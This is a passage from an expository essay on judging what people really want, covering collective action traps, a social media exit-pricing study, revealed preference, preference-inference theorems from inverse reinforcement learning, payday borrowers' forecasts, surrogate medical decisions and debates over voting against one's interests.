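Barrett replies to Sankaran that learning the truth can change what people prefer or which options they think they have, as well as making them aware that they would be better off under some other arrangement. Either change may turn one game into another.

Suppose Ines would lose 20 to shame if she stayed at home while the others revolted, but the landowner has exaggerated the strength of his guards, so she expects to lose 30 by revolting instead of 10. If the others revolt, she expects 70 from joining them and 79.9 from staying at home, so she believes she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Once she learns the truth about the guards, joining is worth 90, and she is in an assurance game. The tenants still have to organise, but now they can succeed. If her shame were worth only 5, however, staying at home would be worth 94.9, and she would still do better there after learning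 the truth.

Sometimes correcting a false belief is enough, without any organising. Barrett imagines a society that lets women do any work they like but teaches them that only domestic life will make them happy. A miserable housewife stays at home because she expects a job to be worse. If she reads a book that changes her mind, she can find a job. Barrett admits that this is too simple, since many women would face pressure from their husbands or a hostile workplace and would prefer not to go first. But they differ in how many other women they need to see working first, so a few converts can set off a cascade like the one among Kuran's reluctant dissidents.

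In Barrett's example of an overlooked option, two party leaders disagree about how to help a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. One wants a welfare bill, the other wants a tough-on-crime bill, and each would rather pass nothing than the other's bill. Both believe that the neighbourhood's problems come from fixed traits of its residents. If they learn that the cause is a lack of social and economic opportunities, they can consider a third bill that would expand those opportunities and that both prefer to passing nothing.

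Buchanan adds that an ideology can keep people from facing a collective action problem at all. If Ines thinks that landowners are naturally superior, that her poverty is her own fault, or that tenants are helpless, she will not even weigh what she could lose in a revolt.

Shared convictions can also solve the problem. The 20 units of shame partly solved it by making her willing to join the others. If she would be ashamed of staying at home even when nobody else revolted, and the shame amounted to more than 9.9 units, she would revolt alone. Buchanan cites Georges Sorel's description of a French revolutionary soldier who dies smiling while his comrades tread on his body to get through a breach in the enemy's defences. Buchanan calls the soldier's beliefs an ideology too, because he uses the word for any shared picture of society that guides people's actions, true or false.

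### Telling the explanations apart

If both explanations are sometimes right, an observer has to find out which one applies to the people he is judging. In *Ideology vs. Collective Action*, Kogelmann argues that philosophers have failed to rule out either explanation in general, and that we should use empirical research to decide case by case.

Heath suggests that one sign of a collective action problem is that nearly everyone already accepts the criticism of a practice "but nothing ever changes". Barrett agrees that this is good evidence but does not think it conclusive, because attitudes may be shifting towards a tipping point while behaviour stays the same, as Kuran's example showed.

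Seeing what gets people to act would be more informative. If Ines is mistaken about the guards, showing her how few there are should change what she is willing to do. If she already knows about the guards and is in an assurance game, that news won't change her decision, but a reliable count of the neighbours who have promised to come may persuade her to join them. In a prisoner's dilemma, she might make the promise herself and then stay at home, unless someone rewards those who come or punishes those who don't.

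Buchanan illustrates punishment with a Vietnamese village in 1968. The Vietcong threaten to kill everyone unless some of the young men join them, and the next day American forces threaten to destroy the village if anyone helps the Vietcong. Both sides are using threats to change what the villagers do, so an observer who took obedience to either side as a sign of what the villagers believed would be badly wrong.

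### Paying to leave and paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the economists said they would later draw a sum at random and might actually offer it, but only to students whose answers implied that they would accept. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average figures for users.

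| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| Leaving when all other participants at the university are asked to leave too | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
| All participants at the university leaving together | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |

The first and last rows are consistent because they compare different things. The average TikTok user would lose $55 by leaving while everyone else stayed, and would gain $24 if everyone left. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse for her than being on a campus where nobody has it. Students who did not use the platforms were even more eager to get rid of them, and 83 per cent of those without TikTok would have paid to have it removed from campus.

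The middle row suggests that the average user is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. She still wanted $39 to leave, even when the researchers were asking everyone else to do so. She may have expected many of the others to refuse, though, so this evidence is not decisive. The share of students who put a positive value on access fell from about 90 per cent in the first case to about 70 per cent in the second, so for roughly one user in five, the prospect of others leaving was enough to make access no longer worth having.

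Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram. The researchers included a maps app for comparison, and only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without it.

The result is much stronger for TikTok, where 60 per cent of users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus, than for Instagram, where 46 per cent did. Yet only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without the app. Users may prefer a month's break with their classmates to losing the app for good. The participants were all college students, who are heavy users and see a lot of each other, so older people might feel less pressure to join in.

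Nobody has to deceive these students to keep them on TikTok, and telling them that they are in a trap would not get them out. But some of them may also be mistaken about how much they would miss. The $55 reflects what they expected to miss, and a student who spent four weeks without the app might find that she had missed very little.

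## What can be inferred from what people do and say

The economists who offered students money to leave TikTok took the students' answers as a measure of what the app was worth to them. Economists usually work this way. If someone takes one thing when she could have had another, they say she has *revealed* a preference for it. The method, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, spares the observer from having to ask what anyone is thinking.

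### What consistent choices show

Suppose Petra is looking at three flats, one by the river, one by the station and one over a bakery. Offered two at a time, she chooses the river flat over the station flat, the station flat over the bakery flat, and the river flat over the bakery flat. One ranking fits all three choices, and an observer can use it to predict that she will choose the river flat if she can have any of them.

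Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two ways of judging welfare from a preference ranking inferred from choices. Some economists think that choices are evidence of what a person really wants. Others think that her choices deserve respect simply because they are hers, and that "preference" is only a convenient summary of them. On either view, a person cannot choose against her preferences, because the observer infers them from her choices. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, standard welfare economics has no concept of a mistake.

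If Petra took the bakery flat over the river flat, no ranking would fit all three of her choices, but the observer still could not say which one was wrong. She might have changed her mind, or noticed damp in the river flat.

Revealed preference therefore doesn't help Marta's brother. Under this method, the fact that Marta declined the job shows that she preferred to stay. This is so even in the version where she had concluded that she ought to accept, because the method infers her preference only from the letter she sent.

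### One loan, three explanations

To find mistakes, an observer has to allow that people sometimes fail to do what they want. He then has to work out both what a person wants and how her wants lead to her actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how difficult this is. Armstrong and Mindermann are computer scientists who hope that machines can learn what people want by watching them, but their result also applies to human observers.

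They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour, including her skill, biases and bad habits. Suppose Nadia takes out a high-interest loan whenever she runs short before payday, and never otherwise. Here are three explanations, with scores for how much she wants each action.

| | What Nadia does | Competent | Perverse | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of money | Borrows | Borrowing 1, not borrowing 0 | Borrowing −1, not borrowing 0 | Both 0 |
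| Not short of money | Does not borrow | Borrowing 0, not borrowing 1 | Borrowing 0, not borrowing −1 | Both 0 |

A competent Nadia chooses the option with the higher score, while a perverse Nadia chooses the one with the lower score and so always gets the opposite of what she wants. If borrowing is a habit, she wants nothing in particular and would borrow whatever the scores were. All three behave identically, but a friend who stopped her borrowing would harm the competent Nadia, help the perverse one and make no difference to the habitual one.

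Nobody seriously believes in the perverse Nadia, but she is only an extreme version of the borrower described in many complaints about payday lending, who keeps doing what she would least want if she were thinking clearly.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour π and any set of wants R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be a planner that produces π whatever wants it is given. Nadia's behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any wants. Some planner would have her borrow before payday even if she wanted to pay as much interest as possible, or to live without money.

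Watching Nadia for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. If he could assume that she always chose well, he could work out what she wants by seeing what she did in enough different circumstances. Without that assumption, he cannot even limit the damage he might do by acting for her. Whatever he does, her behaviour fits some set of wants under which the result falls short of the best she could have had by at least half as much as the worst possible result does.

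### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does little to show what Nadia wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any explanation of Nadia has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and adding "she wants to do whatever she does" or "she wants nothing" then takes hardly any more code.

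A more sensible explanation would be that Nadia wants to keep her flat and underestimates how long she will take to repay. A complete version will be long, because it needs to include how much she underestimates and when, and people's errors vary with the situation in many specific ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

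Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Someone could reply that the shortest way to describe Nadia's behaviour may be to list her aims and her errors, which would make the sensible explanation about as short as the silly ones. Even then, simplicity could not distinguish it from an explanation in which she has the opposite aims and a planner that works against them, because that explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer.

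The observer needs an assumption about how people reason, which he cannot get from watching them. A common one is that people usually choose what is best by their own standards and sometimes make random mistakes, with serious mistakes being rarer. This rules out the perverse Nadia, but it misreads anyone who makes the same mistake repeatedly. If Nadia underestimates the repayments every month, the observer will conclude that she doesn't mind paying interest.

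It may also help to know how a person reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls the bet of a very confident opponent. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he must have the better hand. These wants are opposite, and we could tell which she had if we knew whether she was thinking about the cards or her opponent's manner.

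People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The theorem therefore shows that Marta's brother bases his view of her partly on assumptions about what people like her want and how sensibly they pursue it. It does not show that he is wrong or has no grounds for his view, but if Marta disputes those assumptions, he cannot settle the matter by pointing to what she did.

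### When the observer knows her weakness

Suppose an outside observer knows exactly how someone's choices go wrong. One well-studied weakness is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *t* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of what it would count for today, where *k* measures impatience. As the delay grows, this fraction drops steeply at first and then levels off, so people change their minds as a reward or a cost gets closer.

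*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a value of −1 today, exercising has a value of −16 at the next step, and the benefits have a value of 30 at the step after that. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 on the day of joining, which is better than nothing. The next day, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it seems better to go home. A *naive* person joins and never goes. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and does not join. A *resolute* person joins and then exercises, as she planned.

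They prove that even unlimited data about such a person, together with exact knowledge of how she discounts the future, will generally not show what she would choose if she discounted it differently. A modified version of their example shows why. Jo has the values above, Kim has new ones, and both are naive.

| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Kim | 1 | −1 | 0 |

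Kim enjoys being a member, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Joining is worth 1 to both her and Jo, and exercising the next day is worth −1 to each of them, so they both join and then stay away. But if every day counted equally, Jo would gain 14 by going to the gym once she had joined, and Kim would lose 1. A friend who made them both go would help only Jo, and he could not tell which of them he was helping from the fact that they joined and stayed away.

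The observer could learn more by seeing Jo and Kim in another setting. If someone sold the benefits as a pill, Jo would buy it and Kim would not. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports a proof that seeing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her preferences, apart from a constant. But the observer still has to be right about how she makes decisions.

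Marta's brother also has to know what she believes, because, as Rawat and Rust explain, choices alone cannot reveal both preferences and beliefs. Marta may decline the post because she likes the town or because she thinks the post is temporary. Economists often get round this by assuming that people's beliefs match the actual odds, but that rules out the mistake her brother suspects. Where it is obvious what people want, which is rarely the case in a marriage, researchers can infer beliefs from choices. For example, professional tennis players want to win the game, so economists have used where they serve to infer what they believe about their chances.

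A wrong assumption about how a person makes decisions may be hard to detect. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a method that relies on one still produces a definite set of preferences, but they may not be hers. Rawat and Rust add that an analysis can fit everything someone has done and still wrongly predict what she will do when her circumstances change. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how an oppressed person would choose if she were free.

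*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a test of whether people are choosing as well as they can when paying attention takes effort. If they pass, the test yields a range of possible preferences rather than a single set. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, which matters for someone like a first-time borrower who is still finding out what a loan costs her. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people with confirmation bias, who read new evidence as support for what they already think. Passive observation cannot identify the bias, but an experimenter can identify it by withholding all rewards for a while. This method fails for biases that do not depend on what the person believes.

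### The café and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that allows for both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The model rules out the perverse Nadia by assuming that people try to get what they want. Its people walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One woman takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past the further doughnut branch, and she goes in there. She may have wanted the café and given in to temptation. She may have wanted doughnuts all along without knowing about the nearer branch, or she may like the further one better.

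The model starts with a probability for each kind of person and then gives more weight to the kinds who would be likely to take the observed route. The result depends heavily on which explanations the observer considers, as some invented figures show. Suppose he thinks the woman is equally likely to be a café lover who is easily tempted or a doughnut lover who knows the area. Of the café lovers, 30 in 100 would take this route, but only 10 in 100 of the doughnut lovers would, because most of them would go to the nearer branch. After watching her, he should think it 75 per cent likely that she prefers the café. Now suppose he remembers a third possibility, a doughnut lover who has never heard of the nearer branch, which he thinks was just as likely at the start. If 60 in 100 of these would take the route, the chance that she prefers the café falls to 30 per cent.

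Evans and colleagues compared the model with ordinary people's judgements. When they told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before, the most popular explanation was temptation. When they gave no such background and asked other people to explain the walk in their own words, false beliefs and plain preferences were more popular, and the model gave high scores to the same explanations. In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoided the doughnut shop. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants judged that the person did. A model that did not allow for inconsistency would have favoured doughnuts because the person chose them more often.

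With a margin of error of seven points, 54 per cent is hardly different from an even split. The experiments do show that people readily explain choices by temptation and ignorance, and do not just assume that what someone chooses most often is what she likes best. But the walkers were figures on a map with no real preferences, so nobody could check whether the model or the participants were right. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than agreement with human judges.

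### When a person's own choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid guessing at hidden wants. They describe each choice by the options available and by the circumstances that might sway the chooser without changing what she gets, such as the order of a list or the time at which she decides. Under their rule, *x* is better for someone than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If her choices between the two conflict, the rule does not rank them.

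Suppose Petra chooses the river flat when all three are available. When only two are available, she chooses the bakery flat over the river flat, the river flat over the station flat, and the station flat over the bakery flat. Her choices in pairs form a circle, but the rule still ranks two of the three pairs. It ranks the river flat above the station flat because she never takes the station flat when the river flat is available, and it ranks the station flat above the bakery flat for the same reason. It leaves the river and bakery flats unranked because she takes each of them at least once when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a circle, and that no other rule ranks more pairs without contradicting some choice the person makes.

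They also discuss a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty, an example loosely based on a real experiment. The rule allows us to conclude either that she is better off with nothing, since she chose that from the full shelf, or that thirty jars overwhelmed her and she would be better off with strawberry.

No choice counts as a mistake under the rule alone, then. Bernheim and Rangel allow for mistakes by excluding choices that people make while misperceiving their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left. This doesn't show that they want to be run over, because they choose differently when they notice the traffic. By the same reasoning, an economist could disregard Marta's refusal if she mistakenly thought the post was temporary.

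Jo's case is harder. On the day she joins she chooses exercise, and the next day she chooses to go home. Someone might trust the earlier choice because she was not yet tempted, or the later one because she didn't fully appreciate what exercise is like until then. We could ask her which decision should count, but she would have to answer at some particular time too. If she answered in advance, her answer would be another decision made at a distance, and we could ask whether it should count over an answer given in the moment, and so on without end.

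The rule does not help with the case of the Deferential Wife. If she defers to her husband whenever the question comes up, however it is put, her choices never conflict, so the rule classes deferring as unambiguously better for her.

### Whether true preferences lie underneath

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel. They treat departures from rational choice as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this "preference purification" and object that it relies on a model of a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with her choices.

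Suppose a woman in a canteen takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front, though she knows what both are like and is in no hurry. She may have had no settled preference for the display to distort. An economist who thinks she must really prefer one can call the other choice an error, but correcting her reasoning would teach her only that an item's position is no reason to take it, and she would still have to pick something.

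Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three complaints about purified preferences. The first is that there may be no psychological basis for attributing them to people, the second is that there may be little evidence of what they are, and the third is that governments perhaps ought to help people make choices instead of trying to satisfy preferences they never act on. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that his defence also relies on an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to do without one by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but the canteen customer could make her attitudes fit together by settling on either the cake or the fruit.

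*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the competing approaches by what each gives up. If people's choices depend on context, an economist cannot both hold that what is good for them is independent of context and let their choices determine it.

The objection has little force when someone is wrong about a plain fact. We don't need to assume an inner rational agent to say that the tourist would rather not be hit by a car. The objection is much stronger when an observer's only evidence that a person erred is that she chose differently on another occasion. It may then be neither true nor false that she acted against her preferences, though a hedonist could still say that she would have enjoyed the fruit more.

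### What asking adds

Nadia could tell us why she borrows. If she says that she hates the loans but would lose her flat without them, most people will stop considering that she might be perverse or borrowing from habit. But talking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers her words too, and a thoroughly perverse Nadia would lie. Her answer helps only if we assume that people usually mean what they say, though this is a weaker assumption than that they usually choose well. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. From her purchases alone we would infer that she likes smoking, but she can tell us that she wants to stop.

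Asking people is especially useful for finding out what they believe, because their choices reveal this poorly. Marta's brother can learn with one question whether she thought the post was temporary. Bernheim and Rangel otherwise rely on choices, but they would let an economist disregard a choice if the person says she misunderstood the facts, or if a simple test shows that she did.

People are less reliable about their own values and rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their values changed with the order of the questions. A woman might, for instance, describe her borrowing differently after three questions about debt than after three about her children. In another study, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued with them. People also tend to overlook their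 own biases. An answer deserves more trust if it stays the same when the interviewer reorders the questions or argues against it.

Consistent answers can mislead too, since people may be afraid to say what they think, or may be so used to having little that they sincerely say they want no more. Listeners also interpret answers through their own assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so two interviewers could hear the same answer from Nadia and disagree about whether she had made a mistake.

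Some answers are easier to check. If Nadia says this loan will be her last, the observer only has to wait until she next runs short of money. If she keeps saying so and keeps borrowing, he can show her that she is wrong about something that matters to her decision, without any theory of what is good for her. If she says she expects to borrow again next month, and does, he has lost his best reason for thinking she does not know what she is doing.

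## How outside judgements have fared when tested

Economists have checked more than a thousand forecasts like the one Nadia made about her next loan. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked customers of a large American payday lender how likely they were to borrow again, and then looked up whether they did. They also tested outsiders by asking experts to guess what the borrowers had said. Other researchers have tested how well relatives can speak for patients, and political scientists have used surveys to examine the claim that poor Americans vote against their interests.

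### Payday borrowers and the experts

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. The usual charge is $15 per $100 for two weeks, which comes to 391 per cent a year. More than 80 per cent of American payday loans in 2011 and 2012 were followed by another within 30 days. Critics call this a debt trap because they think people borrow wrongly expecting to be out of debt soon.

The experiment took place in 41 of the lender's shops in Indiana in early 2019. Customers taking out a loan estimated the chance that they would get another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. Indiana requires lenders to report every loan to a state database, so the researchers could see whether each person borrowed again. They got usable answers from 1,205 borrowers, whose average income was $34,000 a year.

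On average, the borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70 per cent. In the control group, whose members got no reward for staying out of debt, 74 per cent did.

The 103 experts were mostly university economists, along with regulators, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Allcott and colleagues told them that borrowers had about a 70 per cent chance of borrowing again and asked what the borrowers themselves would have predicted. The experts' average answer was 40 per cent, so they expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points. Borrowers actually underestimated it by 4 points.

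The experts were closer to the truth about less experienced borrowers. Those who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The rest were right on average. They may have learned from experience, but some people who had badly misjudged earlier loans had probably stopped coming to the shops, so the survey, which was conducted there, would have missed them.

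A new borrower's mistake is about a fact, so someone can correct it by telling her the fact. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Bertrand and Morse told first-time borrowers about the fees and how often people borrow again. Those borrowers then took out fewer loans.

An average forecast can also be accurate when many individual forecasts are wrong. Looking back, 36 per cent of the people Allcott and colleagues asked said they had taken out payday loans more often than they had expected, and 25 per cent said less often. Still, people who had forecast a higher chance of borrowing were more likely to borrow.

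### What borrowers would pay for self-control

A borrower can know she will borrow again and still wish she wouldn't. To find out how many felt this way, the researchers described a $100 reward for taking out no payday loans for eight weeks. They then asked each person to choose between this reward and various sums of money with no conditions attached.

Borrowers expected the reward to cut their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. A borrower who believes this, does not mind risk and thinks she has no trouble with self-control expects to collect the $100 half the time, which is worth $50. But she also expects to give up some loans she would otherwise have taken. Giving up such a loan costs her between nothing and $100, since if it cost her more she would take the loan and lose the reward. If the average is $50, a 20-point fall in borrowing costs her $10, and the reward is worth $40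 to her.

The borrowers valued the reward for staying out of debt at $52. They also disliked risk and would have taken $42 in place of a coin toss for $100, so the reward should have been worth less than $40 to them. They were apparently willing to pay at least $12 for the extra pressure to stay out of debt. Asked directly, 54 per cent said they would "very much" like more motivation to avoid payday loans, and only 10 per cent said they wanted none.

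The experts misjudged this too, as only 56 per cent thought the average borrower would want such motivation. The typical borrower in Indiana expected to borrow again and minded doing so, but many of the experts had pictured someone who did neither.

Borrowers knew their habits well but were much worse at predicting how far the $100 reward would change them. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, a summary of the experiment, reports that 70 per cent of those offered the reward borrowed again, compared with the 50 per cent they had expected. They valued the reward at $52 on average, but it paid out about $30. An adviser who simply trusted their enthusiasm for the scheme would have made the same mistake.

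Whether the loans served the borrowers' interests depends on what "interests" means. If it means money, the loans look bad. The average loan was $373, and this lender charges Indiana's legal maximum fee, which is about $53 on a loan of that size. Someone who renewed every two weeks for eight weeks would pay about $214 in fees and still owe the $373. But the fees don't measure what the borrower would have lost without the loan, such as her car or her flat.

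Allcott and colleagues judged borrowing by a different standard, what borrowers want for themselves when they look ahead. By this standard, borrowers do have a problem. The researchers estimated that when a choice arrives, borrowers give later costs only about 72 per cent of the weight they would give them from a distance. Borrowers seemed to expect this, since their answers implied a figure of 75 per cent. In the published version of the paper, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) conclude from a model based on these estimates that banning payday loans would leave borrowers worse off than existing regulation does. Limits on repeat borrowing might help by getting borrowers to repay sooner, as they wish they would.

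That conclusion is less secure than the forecasts, because the model leaves out other mistakes borrowers might make and gives their long-term wishes priority over their wishes on the day. Many borrowers would also object to the policy it supports. Although 90 per cent wanted at least some extra motivation, they tended to think that restrictions on repeat borrowing would be bad for them.

### Relatives who speak for patients

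The experts were judging strangers, but when a patient cannot speak for herself, doctors turn to people who know her and usually ask them to choose what she would have chosen. To test how well relatives can do this, researchers describe an imaginary situation to patients who can still answer, and separately ask a relative to predict each patient's answer. In one situation, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake. Researchers ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

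Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other representatives predict patients' wishes about treatment. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, the predictions were correct 68 per cent of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those who were simply next of kin, and accuracy was no higher among pairs who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

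*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Conversation may help in some circumstances. In one of the studies, relatives who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted her wishes better than those who had not.

A figure such as 68 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well someone could do by guessing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether, after a stroke, they would want a procedure to remove the clot instead of a drug to dissolve it. Their representatives agreed with them 87 per cent of the time, but nearly everyone preferred the drug, and the representatives identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. Agreement averaged 76.5 per cent across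 four such questions. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

This suggests that a stranger with good statistics might predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a simple rule, based on surveys of the American public, on situations from the earlier studies. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise does not. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for the relatives.

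Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because the situations the rule covered were easier. The researchers also had to decide how to apply the rule when a description called recovery "unlikely" without giving odds. Even so, the rule used no information about the patient, whom the relatives had known for years.

Newer evidence from Switzerland is consistent with this. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over who lived with a partner taking part in the same survey. Each person rated how important various things would be at the end of life, answered three questions about medical treatment, and predicted the partner's responses to both. Between 35 and 81 per cent predicted the partner's answer exactly, depending on the question. Some 42 per cent were wrong even about the general direction of the partner's answer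 on the importance of choosing where to die, compared with only 7.5 per cent on the importance of living without pain.

Partners did best, at 81 per cent, when predicting whether the other would refuse life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovering the capacity to decide. About 95 per cent of the respondents said that they would refuse it, so a stranger who assumed this of everyone would have done better than the partners. About one partner in ten had answered "no idea". Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make the partners look more accurate than they are.

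More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, but the more confident people were only slightly more accurate. On the 11 general questions, those who said they knew their partner's wishes very well averaged about two-thirds of a correct answer more than those who said they did not.

In these studies, a patient's interests are whatever she says she wants, and a relative who gets them wrong has made a factual mistake about her values. But when relatives make real decisions, some put the patient's well-being ahead of her preferences. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made such decisions and asked whether they would use a computer's prediction of what the patient wanted. Five said they would not, because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what she would have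 chosen. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of representatives, mostly educated white American women, gave more thought to the patient's well-being than to her preferences.

Suppose a man correctly expects that his wife would refuse a ventilator, but asks for one anyway because he thinks she will be glad to be alive. He might be right about her welfare, since she is also guessing what life would be like afterwards, and healthy people guess badly about life on dialysis. Studies that treat the patient's stated wishes as the correct answer cannot show how often relatives like him are right about the patient's welfare.

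### What was the matter with Kansas

Commentators on elections often assume that they already know what poor voters want, or ought to want. In *What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2004), the journalist Thomas Frank asked why working-class Americans were voting for Republicans who cut taxes for the rich. He argued that conservatives had won them over with "cultural wedge issues like guns and abortion", while Democrats had stopped talking about class. In return for their loyalty, he wrote, these voters got only "lower wages, more dangerous jobs, dirtier air" and a culture they still disliked.

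The political scientist Larry Bartels tested this account against the American National Election Studies, surveys that go back to the mid-twentieth century. He first counted the poorest third of white voters as the working class and found that they had not become less Democratic. Frank objected that the working class should mean people without college degrees. Bartels repeated the analysis with Frank's definition in *What's the Matter with What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2006). The table gives the percentage-point change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote among white voters without degrees between 1952 and 2004.

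| Family income | Whole country | South | Outside the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −5.9 | −19.7 | −1.0 |
| Top third | −14.6 | −31.6 | −10.4 |
| Middle third | −9.9 | −24.6 | −5.1 |
| Bottom third | +4.5 | −10.3 | +11.2 |

Almost all of the decline in Democratic support among white voters without degrees came from the South, where the party had a near-monopoly under racial segregation and lost it after the national party backed civil rights. Outside the South, the poorest of these voters had moved towards the Democrats.

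Bartels also estimated how strongly voters' opinions on each issue were linked to their votes between 1984 and 2004. Among white voters without degrees, the figure was 1.47 for government spending and 0.56 for abortion, with higher numbers meaning a stronger link. Among white graduates, the figures were 2.28 and 1.21. Abortion had a weaker link than spending in both groups, but the gap was proportionally smaller among graduates. People sometimes adopt the opinions of a party they already support, so these links do not prove that the opinions caused the votes.

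The finding by Larry Bartels that most challenged Thomas Frank's account concerned where voters placed themselves in 2004. More white voters without degrees felt closer to the Republicans than to the Democrats on government spending and jobs, while more felt closer to the Democrats on abortion and the role of women. Many of these voters already preferred Republican economic policies, whereas Frank had described people who gave up the economic policies they wanted for the sake of their values. These voters could still have been wrong about what Republican economic policies would do for them.

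Frank (2020), in *On the Uses of Expertise*, replied that events had proved him right. He pointed out that the poorest third includes pensioners and recent graduates and leaves out many union members. He cited a 2009 study by David Brady and two other sociologists, who classified voters by occupation and found that white working-class men had moved "suddenly and massively" towards the Republicans since 1992, and not only in the South. In 2016, Donald Trump won white voters without degrees by 39 points, and northern industrial states helped him win the presidency.

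Frank was closer to right than Bartels about which way these voters were moving. The 2016 result shows that anyone who took Bartels's figures to mean Democrats had nothing to worry about outside the South was badly mistaken, but it does not show that Bartels misread the elections up to 2004.

Defining these voters by their lack of a degree helps Frank's case about the trend, but makes it harder for him to say that they harmed themselves. In 2004, 40 per cent of white voters without degrees had family incomes above $60,000, and a prosperous electrician may well gain from a tax cut. Income is a better guide than education to who gains from tax cuts and who loses from cuts to benefits, though it is still imperfect, because a union member on a middle income can lose a lot when a government weakens unions.

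### Rich voters against their own pockets

Many rich liberals support higher taxes on themselves, but commentators seldom complain that they vote against their interests. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) compared them with poor conservatives. They suggest that values in politics are like luxury goods, on which people spend a larger share of their money as they get richer. In their view, people who do not have to worry about the rent are freer to vote on principle.

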